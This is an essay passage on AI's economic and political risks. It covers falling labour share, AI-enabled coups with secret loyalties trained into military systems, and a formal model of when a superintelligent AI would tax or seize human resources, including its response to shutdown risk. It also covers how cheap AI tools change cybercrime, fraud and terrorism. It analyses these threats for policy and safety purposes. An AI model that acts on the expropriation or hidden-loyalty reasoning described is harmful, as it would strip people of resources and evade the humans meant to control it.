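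The labour share then depends on what people buy as machine-made goods become cheap. If they soon have all the machine-made goods they want, they will spend the rest of their money on human services, and the labour share could stay high. Trammell expects people to keep spending on new machine-made goods instead, although he says it could go either way. People have since invented thousands of things to buy that a Mongolian in the distant past would not have foreseen. Trammell suggests that the Mongolian might have expected people to get their fill of yurts, yogurt and horses and then spend the rest of their money on singers. He adds that people with unlimited wants, such as those who hope to explore the universe, will save more than others and so may end up owning most of the wealth.

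Imas complains that nobody has the data to settle this, because researchers have barely measured how much people would pay to keep a human in each job. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust any precise forecast, but it doesn't give us grounds to expect that labour's share of income won't fall.

Current figures don't settle the question either. Workers' share of income in American businesses outside farming fell from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It fell to 52.8 per cent in the next quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

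AI probably explains little of this decline. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the labour share was 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000. Most of the fall since then had happened by the early 2010s. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that the recent productivity gains also predate AI. Imas mentions research that finds no long-run fall if the accounting rules are kept the same. The labour share is therefore a poor early warning of the intelligence curse, and even the lowest official figure is far above zero.

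### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A government that no longer needed taxpayers would still need people to carry out its orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plan or work slowly. During South Korea's failed attempt at martial law, some troops sent to parliament were reluctant to use force, and legislators got inside and voted to lift the decree.

Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed many people to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this obstacle to a coup. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and intelligence analysts, a handful of people might manage without them. A president could commission military systems that obey him personally instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys. A few people could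 keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to make AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, outsiders to test the systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most capable ones. If this worked, AI could make coups harder, because plotters can bribe soldiers or threaten their families but can't do the same to machines. But a small group of engineers and officials would decide in advance what every machine will refuse to do, whereas each soldier decides whether to obey when the order comes.

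Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on how earlier coups succeeded or failed. The other chapter on history in *The Intelligence Curse* offers a much older parallel. Because bronze was scarce, only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons from chariots, and they dominated everyone else. Power and wealth became less concentrated after the spread of iron, which was plentiful enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers. Autonomous weapons could reverse this change if a few people controlled them.

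*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research which found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the purchases helped suppress unrest.

This second kind of dependence has little to do with anyone's share of income. Enslaved cotton workers produced a great deal and had almost no power. Pensioners in a democracy have a lot of power although they produce little, because they vote and the government obeys election results. A coup could happen while most people still had well-paid jobs, and a country where wages had become trivial could remain free if its army, human or robotic, stayed loyal to the constitution.

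### How a concentrated economy could become a concentrated government

Carvalho describes what he considers an unlikely worst case, in which economic power turns into political power without anyone planning a coup. In this scenario, rivalry with China and the need for growth lead the US government to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. The government then funds the companies, limits competition between them and guards their secrets, until the industry and the security services are hard to tell apart.

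These companies then absorb much of the rest of the economy. Government backing gives them cheap capital, which they use to buy land, power stations and chip makers. They can also raise prices once customers have dismissed their staff and rebuilt their businesses around AI, because those customers no longer have a good alternative.

As wages fall, the government loses income tax just when more people need support, so it has to negotiate with the AI industry for revenue. The companies gain influence over how the government spends that money. They could also cut off AI services to a firm or a whole country that displeased them, stopping production as workers once could.

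Hadshar made a milder version of the point to 80,000 Hours, saying that AI will make some people, or perhaps a whole sector, extremely rich, and that rich people can already use their money to gain other kinds of power.

### Would competition between AI companies help?

The comparison with oil assumes that whoever controls AI can charge far more than it costs to supply. Imas contrasts electricity with social media, where the platforms kept much of the gain. Electricity transformed the economy, but most of the benefits went to its users, and power companies did not come to run the country. AI could turn out like electricity if open models, which anyone can download and run, stay only six to nine months behind the best ones.

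Such competition would weaken Carvalho's scenario considerably. He accepts that if advanced AI became cheap to develop and run, no company could threaten to cut off a country's access to it. Other companies might still capture the profits, just as Google and Amazon gained more from the internet than the companies that built the network. A six-month lead could also be decisive if AI greatly sped up its own development.

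Competition would not preserve workers' share of income. Restrepo's model already assumes perfectly competitive markets, and nearly all income still goes to the owners of computing power. Competition lowers the price of AI services, but it doesn't provide an income to people who have no money. It also doesn't stop rich families from withdrawing from the market altogether. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and clean its house. The government would have no sales or wages to tax.

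Trammell warns that competition also has a drawback, because companies in a close race have less room to slow down for safety. He suggests that one company could have a comfortable lead while millions of people own its shares. This would spread the income widely, but control could remain with very few people because small shareholders seldom have much say in what a company does.

### Might a rich democracy share the gains anyway?

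Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. An established democracy might treat AI income the same way, especially when a small part of it would make everyone comfortable.

Norway is only one country, however, and its government still needed Norwegians. About 70 per cent of its revenue came from sources other than oil, and it relied on people to staff its offices and army. Norway is good evidence that voters in a well-run democracy can handle a windfall, but we can't infer from it what would happen if those voters also became unnecessary as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The recent fall in the United States' democracy score is another reason not to assume that a rich democracy with long-standing institutions is safe.

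Drago and Laine agree that abundance could soften the effects of inequality and lost power, but argue that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point. They fear that a country which taxed AI to support its citizens would fall behind one that did not. The table suggests that the resulting pressure to neglect people would be worst early on and would ease as AI made the country richer. Doubling wages takes half of the country's income in the first row, which would be a serious handicap in an arms race, but only 1 per cent in the last.

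### Can voters act in time?

Voters still have most of their influence today, so they could tax AI companies or acquire shares in them before wages collapse. Imas worries that a basic income would leave people dependent on whichever politician controlled the payments. Shares, by contrast, would be their own property. Trammell points out that the government could tax consumption, buy shares with the money and hand them out, all without seizing any company.

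It is hard to know which shares to buy, because today's leading AI company could fail while an obscure robotics firm comes to dominate the economy. Trammell thinks this problem is manageable because, excluding the smallest American firms, private companies make up well under 20 per cent of total market value, and people can easily buy a fund that holds all the public ones. If AI made capital extremely productive, even a small holding could soon provide a good living.

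People outside the main AI countries have fewer options. Nigerian voters cannot tax an American company's worldwide profits, and Carvalho expects AI firms to shift profits into tax havens. Trammell thinks countries like Nigeria should start investing in AI now, perhaps through a national fund.

Owning shares protects people more than a monthly payment does, but it still depends on courts and police to enforce it. A ruler who could use force without anyone's cooperation could cancel shares as easily as benefits. Share ownership, which addresses the loss of income, and Davidson and colleagues' proposals, which address the loss of power, would therefore each be of little use if the other failed.

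Voters may also act too late. Imas cites an observation that a two-point rise in unemployment is enough to transform politics, so mass layoffs would probably produce a quick response, but slow displacement might not. Telephone companies gradually replaced their operators with machines from 1920 to 1940, and the operators moved into worse-paid work without causing a national emergency. If AI takes jobs this slowly, workers could lose much of their bargaining power before most voters notice.

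### When the powerful actor is an AI

The discussion so far has assumed that people control the machines. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson, considers an AI system that is much stronger than humans and places no value on their welfare. The system needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson works out when the system would do better by leaving people something than by taking everything.

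If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, an AI that wants their zinc will buy it. If the AI is too strong to punish but people can move to a rival AI's territory, it will usually take only part of what they have, because taking everything would drive them away and the AI would lose what they produce in future.

If people can't leave either, their ruler's stake in what they produce may still give them some protection. The economist Mancur Olson called this stake an encompassing interest. A bandit who rules a village permanently does better by taking a share each year than by taking everything, as a passing bandit would, because the villagers then have a reason to plant again.

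Let *T* be what the AI gets each year by taxing people, *S* what it gets this year by taking everything, and *s* what it gets in each later year after doing so. The AI values a unit of zinc next year at a fraction δ of a unit today. It will tax people instead of taking everything as long as

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

Suppose people produce 100 units of zinc a year and the AI can take 40 of them without discouraging production. If it takes all 100, people will produce only 10 a year afterwards, which it will also take. The right side is 60/90, so the AI will choose taxation if it values next year's zinc at two thirds or more of this year's. At a δ of 0.9, taxing people forever is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190.

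Thompson concludes that an AI will take everything only if it is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave. He expects a superhuman AI to be patient, because it does not age. Some safety researchers propose training AI systems to care only about the near future, to make them less likely to seek power. Thompson warns that this could make a powerful AI more predatory.

An AI with a long potential lifespan may still be impatient. If it might lose its position to a rival, or to humans who shut it down, it has less reason to protect next year's output. If the chance of losing its position is 40 per cent a year, even an AI that otherwise values the future as much as the present will act as if δ were 0.6, and in the example it would take everything.

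Avoiding full predation is also a low standard. Thompson notes that an encompassing interest could equally lead an AI to enslave people. It would give them food, medical care and education only as far as this increased what it could extract from them.

He argues that even an AI with just one opportunity to steal might trade. People could mine only enough zinc for themselves until the AI paid in advance for more, since it cannot steal zinc that is still in the ground. The strategy works only if the AI cannot mine the zinc itself or force people to mine it, and a system strong enough to take everything could probably do both.

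### When people's land is worth more than their work

The encompassing interest protects people only because the AI would lose valuable output by ruining them. In Thompson's model, taking everything always leaves the AI with less in later years than taxation would. But people also occupy land and use energy, water and metals. An AI could replace people with its own machines, and *s* would then be what the machines produce. The table changes only *s* from the example.

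| What the AI gets each year after taking everything | Lowest δ at which it prefers to tax |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | None |

Once machines can produce as much from people's resources as the AI could collect in tax, no amount of patience on the AI's part protects those people. If machines can produce more than that, patience makes people less safe, because a more patient AI gives more weight to the larger income it would get from the machines in later years.

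Thompson would probably reply that people keep a comparative advantage. Even if an AI mined zinc better than people, it might have more valuable uses for its computing power, so it would gain by leaving the mining to them. That is correct as long as supporting people takes no resources that have other uses. Horses could still do useful work after tractors arrived, but farmers got rid of most of them because the land that fed them had become more valuable for other purposes. If a family pays an AI 1 unit a year from land that would yield 50 under solar panels, the AI loses 49 units a year by letting the family stay.

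Restrepo's argument that wages will not fall has the same weak point. Rival AIs would not help much either, because they have no reason to attract people whose output is worth less than the space those people need.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He argues that it would have little reason to steal, and that if it harmed people by accident, for example through pollution, they could pay it to stop. But they could pay only with something it wanted, and a system that strong could just take it.

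People might be safer if the AI could expand into the oceans and space, where Shulman sees most of the unused resources. If people's land made up only a thousandth of what the AI could use, the AI would give up very little by leaving them alone. Even a slight concern for human welfare would then be enough for it to spare them, as it would be for a human owner in the last row of the first table. Thompson's AI has no such concern, so it would take the last thousandth as soon as it would gain more from the land than it would lose by taking it.

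## Would wealth restrain people who misuse AI?

An AI system with no aims of its own can still do great harm if a person uses it to steal or kill. Whether greater wealth would restrain such people depends largely on what they want. Someone who breaks into a bank's computers for money may stop if honest work pays better. But better pay wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to bring about the end of the world, and he may spend everything he has on the attempt.

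### When theft pays better than work

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that offenders weigh crime against honest work much as they would compare two jobs. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *L* the loot. Let *q* be the chance that the police catch the offender, *F* what the punishment would cost him, *c* the cost of the attempt and *w* the honest income he gives up to make it. Crime pays when

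*pL* − *qF* − *c* > *w*

Suppose each attempt takes an online thief a month and has a 10 per cent chance of bringing in 50,000. The table shows what AI might change.

| Situation | Expected loot | Expected punishment | Cost of attempt | Gain from crime | Honest income | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Work |
| Honest income rises by half | 5,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | Work |
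| Honest income rises by half and attempts become cheap | 5,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 3,800 | 3,000 | Crime |
| Honest income and loot both double | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | Crime |

In the last two rows, this person is better off than before even if he stays honest, but crime is now the better choice. Equal growth in loot and honest income cancelled out in Bruner and Oxoby's game. It does not in the last row, because the punishment and the cost of an attempt stay the same. If they doubled too, work would still be the better choice. People lose more by going to prison as their incomes rise, so the table probably exaggerates the danger somewhat.

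In the third row, defenders could make work the better choice again by cutting the chance of success from 10 per cent to just below 8.4 per cent. But software can also make many attempts at once. If the thief can make *n* attempts in the month that one used to take, each needs to cover only a fraction of his lost wages, and crime pays when

*p* > (*qF* + *c* + *w*/*n*) / *L*

To deter a thief who makes 20 attempts a month, defenders must push the chance of success below 2.7 per cent. Doubling the honest wage to 6,000 would raise that threshold only to 3 per cent, whereas with one attempt a month it would rise from 8.4 to 14.4 per cent. Automation therefore weakens the main way prosperity discourages theft. The thief would gain no advantage if the same tools multiplied honest earnings just as fast, but that seems unlikely if customers can buy the work directly from an AI system instead of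 paying a person.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The autumn of 2026 offers a rough test because attacks became much cheaper within a few months, too quickly for incomes to change much. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were exploiting weaknesses that organizations should already have fixed. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the NCSC thought the real change was how quickly, persistently and cheaply attackers could work, using freely available software and inexpensive AI models.

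Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission's *Recent Trends in Personal Data Leaks from Unauthorized Access* lists 166 reports in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) adds that the commission received only 1,256 reports in the whole previous fiscal year.

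On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting organizations around the world, including governments and law enforcement, since at least October. It did not say how many attacks there had been. The warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government and Private Sector* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as US agencies now do.

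These reports fit the third row of the table. An earlier FBI alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), described a tool that lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once. Some attackers hardly paid for their AI. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, cites an Amazon study of groups that stole access to AI services and used it to commit further thefts.

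The size of the increase is uncertain. If a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same leak, and one attack on a cloud provider can expose many of its customers. The 830 Japanese reports could therefore come from far fewer attacks. We also don't know how many involved AI. Nippon.com says people think many did. But ScanNetSecurity's *Similar Cyberattacks May Continue* (2026) reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office called it a possibility.

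The British evidence also calls for caution. As of 3 November, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise. The two statements are compatible because the later one concerned old weaknesses, but the NCSC did not say how many attacks it had counted.

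None of these figures shows why the attackers acted or separates theft from espionage. The FBI calls some attacks on South Korean financial institutions "financially motivated", but Greig reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for another attack with the same tool. In its annual review in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, though it will make them faster and more efficient.

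The figures also can't show whether poverty contributed, because they don't include the attackers' incomes, jobs or home countries. Cheap tools could tempt a well-paid engineer as easily as an unemployed one. The autumn's attacks are fairly good evidence that falling costs can increase cybercrime without any change in prosperity, but they don't show how many attacks there would have been if the attackers had been richer.

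### Fraud across borders

Wealth that stays in rich countries could increase online crime elsewhere. A burglar in Lagos steals mostly from people in Lagos, but an online fraudster there can steal from a pensioner in Ohio. If the fraudster could earn $200 a month honestly, a single $2,400 fraud brings in a year's pay. An American on $62,000 a year earns $2,400 in about two weeks. Growth in the United States increases what the fraudster can steal without raising the wage he would give up.

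People reported $20.9 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only 4 per cent of those losses, but the average loss in those complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. AI's true share is probably higher, since victims often cannot tell that a message or voice is AI-generated.

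The World Cybercrime Index, which the sociologist Miranda Bruce and colleagues published in 2024, asked 92 experts where cybercriminals live. Russia ranked first, Ukraine second, Nigeria fifth and Romania sixth, but the much richer United States and Britain ranked fourth and eighth. Low wages may help explain the rank of Nigeria, where the experts mostly reported scams that need little technical skill. They can't explain the whole ranking, because many poorer countries ranked far below Russia and Romania. Online crime also takes skill, a good internet connection and police who ignore it. The index measures what experts believe, so it may partly reflect countries' reputations.

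Some fraudsters are coerced. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited credible estimates that criminal gangs were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. Recruiters lure people, many of them with degrees, by offering good jobs abroad. Guards then confine them in compounds and beat those who resist or earn too little. Better jobs at home would make the false offers less tempting, but the gang bosses decide how much fraud to commit, and the captives' wages don't influence them.

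Great wealth does not seem to satisfy those bosses. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged the chairman of Prince Group, a large Cambodian conglomerate, with running such compounds, and sought to confiscate bitcoin then worth about $15 billion. The group denies the accusations. If they are true, he kept stealing from people far poorer than himself when he already had more money than he could spend.

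AI could free the captives without reducing the fraud. Gangs need captives mainly to chat with victims for weeks and win their trust, and language models can now do this in many languages. A gang that replaced its captives with language models would no longer have to house or guard anyone, and could approach many more victims.

### Income and terrorism

Cash payments have reduced some kinds of theft but seldom violence, and terrorists have even less reason than ordinary killers to care about their income. In 2003 the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková studied 129 members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah who died in its service. About 28 per cent came from poor families, compared with 33 per cent of Lebanese of similar age, and 47 per cent had attended secondary school, compared with 38 per cent. Many died fighting Israeli soldiers, so they may have had more in common with guerrillas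 than with terrorists who attack civilians. But Krueger and Malečková also cited research which found that Palestinian suicide bombers were less likely to be poor than other Palestinians and much better educated.

The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita pointed out that terrorist groups choose which volunteers to send. Suppose a slump leads fifty labourers and five engineers to volunteer, and the group needs five people. If it picks the engineers, all its attackers will be well educated, even though the slump led them to volunteer. Consistent with this, Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor later found that Palestinian groups used better-educated and more experienced suicide bombers when unemployment was high. A terrorist's own background is therefore poor evidence about whether the economy affects terrorism.

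Comparing countries avoids this problem but creates others. In 2006 the economist Alberto Abadie used a risk firm's ratings of terrorism in nearly every country, and found that poor countries faced no greater risk than rich ones once he accounted for political freedom and other differences. Risk was highest in countries with intermediate political freedom, and lower in both strict dictatorships and full democracies.

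Walter Enders, Gary Hoover and Todd Sandler argued that earlier researchers had missed the effect of income on terrorism because they tested for a linear relationship. In data on attacks from 1970 to 2010, they found terrorism concentrated in middle-income countries, with less in the poorest and the richest. After the early 1990s, as left-wing groups declined and religious ones grew, the peak moved towards poorer countries. A plausible explanation is that people in very poor countries lack the means to organize attacks, while those in rich countries have more to lose and face better police.

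If so, growth could increase terrorism in a very poor country before reducing it. AI might also change the relationship between income and terrorism. If the poorest countries have had little terrorism because would-be terrorists there lacked skills and money, cheap expert help from AI would weaken that restraint long before incomes there reached European levels.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader Shoko Asahara preached that the world was about to end, had plenty of money and educated members. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and, by some estimates, $1 billion in wealth from members' donations and businesses such as computer shops. On 20 March that year, members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The five men who released the gas included a heart surgeon and three physics graduates.

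These men gave up excellent careers in what was then one of the richest and safest countries in the world. By Becker's reasoning, their high opportunity cost should have stopped them, but they valued Asahara's approval and their own salvation more than a salary. The cult's wealth made it more dangerous by paying for laboratories and equipment.

Despite the cult's wealth, its attempts to make biological weapons killed nobody, and its subway attack caused far fewer deaths than its leaders had hoped. Researchers who later interviewed members found that the cult had lacked practical know-how and often promoted people for loyalty instead of skill. A group with the same money and beliefs could be much deadlier if AI supplied the missing expertise. Most rich cults never kill anyone, so Aum is little evidence of how common such groups are, but it shows that prosperity does not always prevent them.

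### When a few people can do great harm

Average rates of violence are a poor measure of a danger that comes from a handful of people. Suppose a country of 100 million becomes much richer through AI. Its murder rate halves, and the number of people who want to kill on a vast scale falls by 90 per cent. But AI also raises the share of people able to attempt it from one in a thousand to one in ten. Assume that anyone both willing and able has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing a million people.

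| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Murders a year | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| People who want to kill on a vast scale | 100 | 10 |
| Number of those who are able to | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average deaths a year from vast attacks | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Average deaths a year in total | 6,000 | 12,500 |

The country has become twice as dangerous, but its people would probably not notice. There is about a 90 per cent chance of a decade without a vast attack, and in that case the official figures will show only that murder has halved. The numbers are invented, but such a decade would be weak evidence of safety, just as a decade without war is.

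### Do rich societies defend themselves better?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect richer societies to spend more on safety, which could offset the greater number of capable attackers. If better defences cut each attacker's yearly chance of success from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, average deaths from vast attacks would return to 1,000, and the country would be safer than before. AI can help improve defences. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said it was helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand in one month.

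In the short term, however, AI may help attackers more than defenders. Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports this view from David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, who thinks automatic defences are not yet reliable enough to work alone. An attacker loses little if one of a thousand attempts fails, but a hospital cannot let an unreliable system shut down its computers. The NCSC also says in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers.

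Rich countries also don't always buy the protection they can afford. The NCSC says that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen, and in *Cyber chief* it blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed. One reason may be that companies don't bear all the harm from a breach. Suppose a repair costs a company 100 and would prevent expected losses of 80 to the company and 200 to its customers. The company has no financial reason to make the repair. That would still be true if growth raised all three figures in proportion, but not if the law made the company compensate its customers.
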